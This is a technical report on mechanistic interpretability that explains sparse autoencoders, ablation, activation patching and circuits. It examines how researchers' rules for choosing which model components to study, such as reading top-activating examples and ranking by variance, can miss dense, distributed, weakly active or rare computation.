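# Which model components interpretability researchers choose to study and what that choice misses

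## What interpretability researchers take apart, and with what tools

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. Most of this work is on language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Training sets a model's internal numbers automatically, so no engineer wrote down how the finished model works, and researchers have to take it apart to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as three steps: dividing the network into simpler parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

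A large model has more parts than anyone can look at. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. A model of that depth with internal vectors 10,000 numbers wide would contain nearly four million neurons, if its layers had the usual proportions. Other ways of dividing a model produce even more parts. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) built a dictionary of 16 million entries for the activity at a single layer of GPT-4. Researchers therefore have to choose which components to study (a component is any part of a network that they can study on its own). Their selection rules may be explicit criteria or just habits. If those rules favour certain kinds of computation, researchers will get a lopsided picture of the model, however carefully they study each component.

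### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer this vector passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed a way of picturing the process that most later work has adopted. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. The stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is just the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added:

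$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

The two terms in the sum are the two halves of a layer. The attention half consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes a weight for each earlier token, collects information from the tokens with high weights, and writes it into the current token's stream. The other half, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation on that token. The neuron then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. (For a head or a whole layer, "activation" means the vector that it outputs.)

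The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which is still few for the number of neurons that communicate through it. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one.

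After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so only the differences between logits matter. If the logit of "Paris" is 1 higher than that of "Rome", Paris is about 2.7 times as probable. This difference is 1 nat, the unit of log-probability with base $e$. A difference of 2 nats would make Paris about 7.4 times as probable. A model's overall loss, also measured in nats, is the average negative log-probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. Probabilities are a worse measure of a component's contribution than logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the same gain of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the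 probability started.

### Why single neurons are awkward units

The obvious approach, writing down what each neuron detects, works for some neurons in image models but mostly fails in language models, because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning it fires for several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads are polysemantic too.

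Researchers therefore distinguish neurons from features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the output the model is about to produce, that the model represents internally. Researchers usually work on the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space of all values that an activation vector can take. If two features with directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are present with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, the activation is $a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2$. A direction need not line up with any one neuron. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect features to align with single coordinates, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour.

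The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in networks small enough to understand fully. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent on 80 percent of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

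The pentagon arrangement works well only if features are seldom present together. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If one feature is present at strength 1, a readout along either neighbour's direction gives a false reading of 0.31, and the two remaining directions give −0.81, which a ReLU turns into zero. Subtracting a small threshold removes the 0.31 as well, but also shrinks the true reading. If two features are present and the one between them is absent, the absent one reads 0.62 and the present ones only 0.19 each. Spaces with many dimensions have far more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

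How far this carries over to large models is less certain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that polysemantic neurons would also appear if a network stored its features in perfectly separate directions that didn't line up with the neurons. There is good evidence for the weak claim that some features are directions, but the strong claim that all are has counterexamples, including features that models lay out around a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. The most popular tool in the field is nevertheless based on the premise that features are sparse, one-dimensional directions.

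### Sparse autoencoders, step by step

That tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs a larger network's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each entry a latent rather than a feature because it may not match anything the model represents. They attach an SAE to one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 20, and train it on activations from a large body of text. Given an activation $x$, the SAE does the following.

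1. An encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix and adds a constant to each result, which gives one score per latent.
2. An activation function sets most of the scores to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and zeroes the others. JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent.
3. A decoder multiplies each surviving score by its latent's own fixed direction and adds up the results to give the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$.

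Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and any thresholds to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{sparsity penalty})$$

The first part is the squared length of the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, the original activation minus the rebuilt one. The second part penalizes the use of latents. In the original design, this penalty was the sum of the latents' activations, which also shrinks all of them. The JumpReLU SAEs of *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, use a penalty on the number of active latents instead. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, since $k$ already fixes that number. Faithful reconstruction and sparse description conflict, as *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains, and $\lambda$ (or $k$) sets the trade-off between them.

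Two figures summarise where an SAE ends up. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction fails to reproduce:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than guessing the mean every time.

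A toy case makes this concrete. Take a three-dimensional activation $x = (5, 4, 2)$ and a dictionary of five latents, and suppose the encoder gives them the scores 5, 2, 1.6, 0.3 and −1. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps the first two. Let the first latent's direction be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the second's (1, 0, 0). The decoder then computes

$$5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 \times (1, 0, 0) = (3, 4, 0) + (2, 0, 0) = (5, 4, 0)$$

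The leftover vector is (0, 0, 2). Its squared length is 4, and the squared length of $x$ is 25 + 16 + 4 = 45, so the SAE has missed about 9 percent of it. (If the mean activation is zero, this is also the FVU for that one token.) A later neuron that took its input only from the third coordinate would still lose all of that input, receiving 2 from the original and 0 from the reconstruction.

Suppose also that the third latent, which scored 1.6, points along (0, 0, 1). Keeping it would have reduced the leftover to (0, 0, 0.4), less than half a percent of the squared length. The dictionary contained the right entry, but TopK discarded it because two others scored higher. A JumpReLU SAE would have kept it if that latent's threshold were below 1.6.

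### Ablation and activation patching

An SAE shows what is present in an activation, but not whether the model uses it. To find that out, researchers intervene by changing a component's output while the model is running and seeing what happens to the prediction.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's output or replaces it with a reference value. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation with the component's output on another, randomly chosen text. Researchers repeat resample ablation with many texts and average the effects. The choice of method matters because the mean can be a value the component never produces. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half of all tokens and 10 on the other half, mean ablation inserts a 5, whereas resample ablation always inserts a 0 or a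 10.

Setting a component's output to zero is an arbitrary choice, and it can push a model into states that never occur in normal use. Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to normal, but, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, they delete only the information that varies across the chosen texts. A component that outputs the same vector on every text will therefore look useless under mean ablation, even if the model would fail without that vector. This helps researchers who are studying one narrow task, since it keeps general grammar processing out of the results, but it can hide components that matter to someone asking what selective study leaves out.

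Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises against that of "Rome", the component carries information about which landmark the text mentions. Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry that information. When the saved activation comes from a randomly chosen prompt, this is the same operation as resample ablation, and many papers use the terms interchangeably. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the effect by the difference between the two logits, as does *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language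 Models* (2023).

The map shows only what differs between the prompts. A component that helps the model predict a place name, regardless of which place, behaves identically in both runs and so doesn't appear on the map.

Researchers can also miss real parts of a mechanism if they copy activations in only one direction, whether from a successful run into a failing one or the reverse. Suppose a correct answer requires two components, A and B. Copying A's good activation into a failing run restores nothing, because B is still wrong, but copying A's bad activation into a successful run breaks the answer. If either component is enough on its own, the pattern reverses. Copying A's good activation restores the answer, and copying its bad activation has no visible effect because B still produces the answer. Transformers contain both arrangements, including backup heads that take over when researchers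 disable the usual ones.

### Circuits

A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. In the standard example, two attention heads enable a model to continue a repeated phrase. Suppose a text has mentioned "Marta Kowalski" and now says "Marta" again, and each name is a single token. The previous-token head, in an early layer, adds information to each position about the token just before it, so the position of "Kowalski" carries the information "preceded by Marta". The induction head, in a later layer, uses this information to attend from the second "Marta" to "Kowalski", and raises the logit for "Kowalski". Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in a model with only two layers and no MLPs.

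In larger models, a circuit nearly always includes only some of the components that have an effect on the behaviour. Researchers have formal tests of whether the chosen components reproduce the behaviour and whether they omit anything the model uses. In newer work, the parts of a circuit are often latents instead of whole heads and layers. These latents come from transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate what a layer computes. An extra "error" term accounts for whatever the latents fail to reproduce.

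### Four kinds of computation that selective study might miss

These tools, and the habits around them, lead researchers to favour components that are usually inactive, occasionally very active, and able to change the model's output on their own. A mechanism can differ from this profile in four ways, and may differ in several at once.

A component can be dense, meaning that it is active on a large share of tokens. For latents, this report usually sets the threshold at 10 percent. For example, a latent that tracks how far into a sentence the current token is would be active on nearly every token. A sparsity penalty adds to the training loss on every token where such a latent is active.

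Computation can also be spread across many components. If forty attention heads each add 0.05 nats in favour of the right answer, together they multiply its odds by more than seven, but removing any one of them barely changes the odds. Heimersheim and Nanda report that many components generally contribute to a model's performance and no single one is decisive. Barez and colleagues add that many behaviours use several redundant pathways.

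A neuron can play a different role when it is only weakly active. It might reach its highest activations on French text and, at a tenth of that strength, help the model spell French loanwords in English. A researcher who reads only the neuron's top examples would label it "French" and miss its role in spelling. TopK discards small activations by design, and Gao and colleagues count this as a benefit because the remaining examples that activate a latent have more in common.

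Finally, a feature can be rare, such as a response to a particular password that appears once in a million tokens. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites evidence that how often a feature occurs predicts whether an SAE learns it. The paper's own measurements used about 247,000 token activations, and a random sample of that size would have a nearly 80% chance of not containing the password.

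## How researchers choose which components to study

To explain part of a model, researchers choose a behaviour, a place in the model, a way of ranking the components there, some examples to read, a standard that explanations must meet, and the results to publish. Each choice excludes something, usually for a sensible practical reason.

### From a behaviour to a shortlist

Researchers tend to pick behaviours with a short answer that is easy to check. They often study indirect object identification, in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures how well the model does. In the standard account, GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, solves this task in three steps: it finds the names, drops the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. Stephen Casper,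 an AI safety researcher, tried the model on a sentence where these steps would fail because the right answer is a name that has already appeared twice, and GPT-2 small still got it right. The model can therefore identify indirect objects in ways that sentences like the one about Mary and John don't reveal, and a circuit found with such sentences doesn't explain them.

Researchers then choose which layer and token to study. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) ran activation patching on GPT-2 small doing this task. At the last token, one attention head in layer 9 restored the whole gap between the two runs, and the next two heads restored 32 and 11 percent of it. Munigety then trained an SAE only on that layer at that token. This is an efficient way to find a mechanism, but it misses heads that matter only in combination and information at other tokens. Munigety notes that analyzing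 a single position doesn't suit names like "Bartholomew", which GPT-2 splits into several tokens.

Researchers also screen an SAE's latents before studying any of them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automatic explanations, kept a latent only if its highest activation on the test texts exceeded a threshold. It had to draw 2,000 latents from the model Apertus-8B to get about 250 that passed. A screen like this removes latents that always activate weakly, along with any whose trigger doesn't occur in the test texts.

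Other researchers select latents by how often they are active. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, sampled latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency. An earlier design used more frequently active latents, but almost none of them had a clear interpretation. Switching to less frequently active latents made sense for a study of efficient automatic labelling, but it left the frequent ones unexplained.

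A third way to rank components is by selectivity, meaning how much more strongly they respond to one category than to others. Munigety's shortlist used this rule. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in image models, neurons selective for one class of image looked promising until researchers found that they could harm performance.

### Top-activating examples and the BERT illusion

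To find out what a component responds to, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text, sort the passages by the component's activation, and read the top ten or twenty. If those passages share a theme, researchers use it as the component's label.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested this method on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a general sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they took a vector of 768 numbers from BERT's last layer and treated each coordinate as a neuron.

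The Quora sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 all asked about the meaning of a song. Its top sentences from the question-answering passages described historical events and began with a date, while those from the novels showed characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have had a clear but misleading label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

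The researchers then checked how common this was. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw. The table gives the number of sets in which both found a pattern.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) |
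| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) |

A neuron's top examples do have a pattern in common, but the pattern changed with the collection the examples came from. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Top examples for random directions also shared a pattern as often as those for neurons. If researchers had kept every direction whose top examples shared a pattern, they would have kept nearly all of them, including the random ones.

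Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this illusion to how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in any given direction are often neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so its farthest sentences have little to do with those of another dataset. The most outlying 1 percent of Quora questions supplied 48 percent of all top activations, although the illusion persisted without them. Annotators also varied in how many patterns they found, with one finding 23 in 40 directions and another finding 40 in 25.

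The neurons still carried some meaning. For about 2 percent of the pairs of neurons and words that the researchers checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose, which is far more than chance would produce. These trends run through the whole range of activations, so they are hard to find by reading ten sentences from the top of that range.

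This result came from one model, mostly from its last layer, with one vector per sentence. Later researchers have tried to avoid the problem by choosing units that behave more consistently. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token, and argues that these should behave consistently whatever the context. The top prompts for these neurons also came from at least two datasets. These choices make the labels more reliable but restrict them to a special kind of neuron.

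### What the weaker activations contain

Reading only a component's top examples can mislead researchers studying image models, because the component doesn't do the same thing at every strength. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. The images that produce lower activations are often very different from the top images and can't be reliably predicted from them. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts.

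*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, first published in 2024, also reports that latents fit their labels less well as their activation weakens. The researchers were less troubled by this because they expected very weak activations to mean little. They also found that setting activations below a threshold to zero made latents more specific without adding much to the reconstruction error. These are fair reasons to ignore the weakest activations, although even a small reconstruction error can include something that later layers use.

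There is also direct evidence that the middle and lower ranges contain something worth explaining. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used one language model to write explanations for latents in Gemma 2 9B, and had a model use each explanation to predict where the latent would be active. Explanations scored significantly better when the writer saw examples from the whole range of activations than when it saw only the top ones. If the weaker activations had been noise, the extra examples shouldn't have helped. (The scores measure how well an explanation predicts a latent's activity, so they leave open what the latent does for the model.)

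Most scoring methods check only whether a latent was active, so they treat faint and very strong activations alike. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a harder test that divides a latent's activations into low, medium and high groups, takes one passage from each, and has a language model rank the three by activation strength using only the explanation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) instead assigns a concept to a band of activation around the concept's average, so one neuron can carry different labels at different strengths.

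*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) warns that plotting only the strongest samples can leave an empty gap where the weak ones would be. A reader could easily mistake this gap for proof that the latent switches cleanly on and off.

### Why some components are easier to explain

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) partly explains which components this style of reading favours. Liu and Han used independent component analysis, which searches for directions along which the distribution of activations is as unlike a bell curve as possible. They measured this by excess kurtosis, which is about zero for a bell curve and large when activations along a direction are near zero on most tokens and extreme on a few. The directions that SAEs learn also have higher excess kurtosis than random ones, though SAEs are not trained to find such directions.

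Liu and Han then measured how much text each component needs to become strongly active. They took passages on which the component was strongly active, removed everything before the last token, and restored the earlier tokens one at a time until the component was again among the 15 strongest, up to a limit of 11 tokens. In all three models they studied, components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50.

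Two of their components show why this matters for labelling. One, with a kurtosis of 298, responds to the word "after" and depends only on that word. Another, with a kurtosis of 23, responds when a text repeats an earlier section heading, and depends on 7.7 tokens on average. Anyone reading top examples will spot the first pattern at once, but the second is harder to spot because its cause lies further back in the document, perhaps outside the snippet on the screen.

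Liu and Han treat the link only as a correlation. Their results also show that careful annotators can label more than the easy cases. Annotators took 150 components at random, tested their labels with prompts written for that purpose, and reached a high-confidence label for 127. But all 150 came from a method that searches for directions with unusual statistics, so the audit can't show how many ordinary-looking directions people could label. A researcher who starts with sparse components and keeps the ones that are easy to explain will probably end up with too many detectors of words and short phrases.

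Many studies also set a minimum score for a component to count as interpretable. In the Boltz-1 study, a judge saw four genuine examples for a latent and one intruder, and the latent counted as interpretable if the judge found the intruder at least half the time, compared with 20 percent by guessing. Only 61 of the 141 latents passed even a looser statistical test. Researchers sometimes filter latents before scoring them. For one analysis in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they selected latents with straightforward interpretations so that automatic scoring would be more reliable.

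An explanation of a neuron can be plausible without identifying what the model uses. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested explanations written by GPT-4 by intervening on the neurons that the explanations linked to a given concept. On most tasks, this changed the model's behaviour about as much as intervening on randomly chosen neurons.

### Fifteen latents out of 1,024

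In a study of indirect objects, Munigety measured how much a shortlist of components leaves out. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 latents on 2,000 prompts built from the task's template. About 87 latents were active on an average prompt. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one latent responded strongly when that name was the right answer and weakly when it was the repeated name. Munigety selected 15 of these latents and measured how much of the variation in the activations they could reconstruct on 500 new prompts.

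| Latents used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| The most active latent on each prompt | 25% |
| The ten most active latents on each prompt | 84% |
| The fifteen name-selective latents | 30.7% |
| The full SAE | 99.7% |

The shortlist's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.693, meaning it explains 30.7 percent of the variance, while the full SAE's FVU is 0.003. These figures don't show that the shortlist captures less than a third of how the model does the task. Each of the fifteen latents mostly responds to a different name, so probably only one or two are strongly active on any one prompt. The fairest comparison is therefore with the single most active latent, which explains 25 percent, and by that standard the shortlist's 30.7 percent is respectable.

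The prompts also varied in their places, objects and word order. Variance weights these differences equally whether or not the model uses them to choose a name, so some of the missing 69 percent may have nothing to do with the task. The 99.7 percent also doesn't show that the SAE would do as well on other text, since Munigety trained and tested it on the same narrow kind of sentence.

The figures show that the description "this activation represents Mary as the answer" covers a minority of what the activation contains, and nobody has interpreted the rest. To test how much the shortlisted latents matter, Munigety removed them. Removing one lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where the name associated with that latent was the answer. Removing all fifteen lowered the average logit difference over all prompts from 3.71 to 3.33, but the model still answered 98 percent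 of them correctly, so it has other ways of reaching the answer.

The same study has a more direct example of what the selection rule missed. When Munigety tried eight new names, none of the ten most selective latents was the most active one for any of them. Another latent was most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, a second for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. These three were already in the dictionary but had not ranked highly on the original 16 names.

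Munigety also reports that the more selective latents had smaller effects on the answer, with a correlation of −0.56. But with only ten latents, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time, and the least selective latent also had a fairly small effect. The result is a reason to compare selectivity with ablation effects on a larger scale, but it doesn't yet support the view that more selective latents tend to have smaller effects.

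### Cherry-picking and existence proofs

Finally, researchers choose which results to publish. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that judging by eye leads to cherry-picking, intentional or not. Readers who see a striking picture of a neuron tend to assume that the picture represents the neuron and the neuron represents the network.

Casper later made the charge more specific. A large network contains an enormous number of small subnetworks, and some will look meaningful by chance. Casper argued that researchers in well-known work on image models presented a few that looked coherent without correcting for how many they could have examined. The same problem applies to tasks. Papers on detecting curves, adding numbers in modular arithmetic and identifying indirect objects didn't explain how those tasks were chosen, so readers can't tell whether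 researchers tried others and dropped them. Casper also worried that if papers show only the best cases, researchers will develop methods with good best cases and may neglect the average one. Casper did not claim that the published circuits were wrong, and found the evidence for several fairly compelling.

If a researcher tests 10,000 latents for a link with some concept and none has one, about 500 will still appear linked at the usual 5 percent significance level. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of the field, also raises this concern and calls for methods that correct for these false positives when researchers screen thousands of neurons.

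*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a method that limits false discoveries. The method builds a synthetic copy of each latent that has the same statistical relationships with the other latents but no link of its own to the concept being studied. A latent counts as a discovery only if it does clearly better than its copy. The method accepted 129 latents and limited the expected share of false discoveries to 10 percent, or about 13 latents. Stricter tests make the shortlist more trustworthy but not more representative, because they also reject more latents whose link to the concept is real but weak.

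A single example can prove that a mechanism exists, even if researchers picked it selectively. Induction heads in one small transformer show that training can produce such a mechanism, however the researchers came to look there. Sampling heads at random would have been a slow way to find them. Cherry-picking is a valid objection only when someone makes a broader claim, for example that most heads work like this or that the listed components account for most of the model's behavior. Such claims require a random sample or a measurement of what the listed components leave unexplained.

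Some papers now give a rule for choosing which components to show. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* displays the first four latents in its dictionary so that readers can see some that nobody handpicked. Committing to such a rule in advance helps because outsiders can rarely detect cherry-picking afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reached that conclusion about a different kind of explanation, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been higher". Even with generous access to the process, an inspector often couldn't distinguish deliberate selection from ordinary variation.

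### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An existence proof still needs a real example, and one way to check that the example is real is to apply the same method to a network that has learned nothing. Neuroscientists did something similar in 2009 when they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested.

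Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted this better than chance. They propose that researchers also run every analysis on randomised copies of the network, and accept only results that stand out from those. For classifiers like theirs, this test, which they call a very low bar, removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

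Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They picked 100 latents at random from each SAE, had a language model write explanations, and scored how well the explanations picked out the tokens that activated each latent. In the larger models, latents from trained and random networks got similar scores, but in the smallest models, those from random networks scored noticeably lower. A control in which every token received a fresh random vector scored close to chance, so the test could detect a complete absence of structure.

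This result shows that ranking latents by explanation score does not in itself favour the ones that training created. It doesn't show that the latents of trained models are illusory. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still passes on some of the structure of its input, which an SAE may describe correctly. The variety of tokens that latents respond to did distinguish the networks. Latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas those in random models responded to only one or a few. Together with the ICA results, this suggests that latents get high explanation scores for responding to particular words, which they can do even in a network that has learned nothing.

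In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted the SAE and left the language model unchanged. Their restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour. In the version that matched ordinary SAEs on interpretability, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. An SAE can still learn a good deal under this restriction, because each latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature, while two random directions in the model they used would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

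Their other experiment avoids this problem because they made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. Four SAE designs each explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A researcher could read every latent in one of these SAEs and still not see most of the features.

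## Why the strength of a signal need not match its importance

Most of these selection rules favour strong signals. Researchers read the passages that activate a neuron most, discard latents that never exceed a threshold, and judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how much variance it reproduces. Variance measures how much a signal changes across tokens, not how much the model's predictions depend on those changes.

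### Variance times curvature

Pick a direction in activation space and let $a$ be the activation's coordinate along it on a given token. Over many tokens, $a$ has mean $\bar{a}$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Mean ablation replaces $a$ with $\bar{a}$ and leaves the other coordinates alone. The cost is the resulting rise in the loss, which a second-order expansion around $a$ approximates:

$$L(\bar{a}) - L(a) \approx -g\,(a - \bar{a}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,(a - \bar{a})^2$$

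Here $g$ is the slope of the loss at $a$, and $c$ is its curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes as $a$ moves. The average of $(a - \bar{a})^2$ over all tokens is the variance. If the slope term averages out to zero, and the curvature is unrelated to how far $a$ is from its mean, what remains is

$$\text{average cost} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,c$$

where $c$ now stands for the average curvature.

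We have good reason to expect the slope term to vanish for a neuron. If the loss tended to slope upwards when the neuron was above its mean and downwards when it was below, shrinking the neuron's output weights would reduce the loss, so training would already have shrunk them. The argument is weaker for an arbitrary direction in the residual stream, because no single set of weights controls it.

The other assumptions fail more easily. The loss has to resemble a parabola over the whole distance between $a$ and its mean, which is unlikely for very large signals. The curvature also has to be systematically no different on tokens where $a$ is far from its mean. A latent that is zero on most tokens and matters only when active would break this assumption. The estimate therefore can't replace an ablation, but it shows why variance alone is an incomplete guide to importance.

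Suppose direction A has a hundred times the variance of direction B, but B has 500 times the curvature.

| Direction | Variance | Curvature | Share of variance | Cost of mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.001 | 99% | 0.05 nats |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.25 nats |

Signal A accounts for 99 percent of the variance, but ablating it lowers the geometric average probability of the correct token by only 5 percent, compared with 22 percent for signal B. A therefore accounts for only a sixth of the total increase in loss from the two ablations. A reconstruction that kept A and dropped B would still look excellent, with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.01.

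Ranking by variance would have put A and B in the right order if B's curvature had been less than 100 times A's. But curvature can differ by any amount, because a network can compute the same thing with strong or weak signals. If we divide a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiply its outgoing weights by 10, the network's output stays the same on every input. The neuron's activations are now a tenth as large, so their variance is a hundredth of what it was, while the curvature is a hundred times higher. Ablating the neuron has the same effect as before, but a researcher who ranks neurons by raw activation strength would move it down the list.

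Small increases in loss can also add up. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. Coordinates along these directions, the principal components, are uncorrelated, so if the curvature is the same on every token, the estimated increase in loss from removing several components is the sum of their separate increases. Removing one component with a variance of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.4 would raise the loss by only 0.002 nats, but removing 500 of them would raise it by 1 nat. That is 20 times the increase from removing A, although the 500 components together have only a twentieth of A's variance.

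### Two dimensions with 90 percent of the variance

The variance of activations in real language models can be spread very unevenly across directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this in Pythia-160M, a small open model, using about 66,000 activations from 88 articles. From layer 3 to layer 7, one direction held more than 90 percent of the variance. In copies of the model with random weights, the leading direction held about 4 to 5 percent.

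After the model's final normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size, the leading direction accounted for only 6 percent of the variance. This is the result to expect if a few extremely long vectors had supplied most of the variance before normalisation. Models of this kind also normalise the residual stream before each layer processes it, so raw variance is a poor measure of what later layers receive.

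In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) tested whether GPT-2 small could work with only its high-variance directions, to find out which parts of a model developers can compress. After layer 3, two of the residual stream's 768 dimensions held 90 percent of the variance. Salfati projected the activations in layers 3 to 8 onto the top principal components, discarded the rest, and measured the model's perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 47 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 47 equally likely tokens.

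| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.1 nats |
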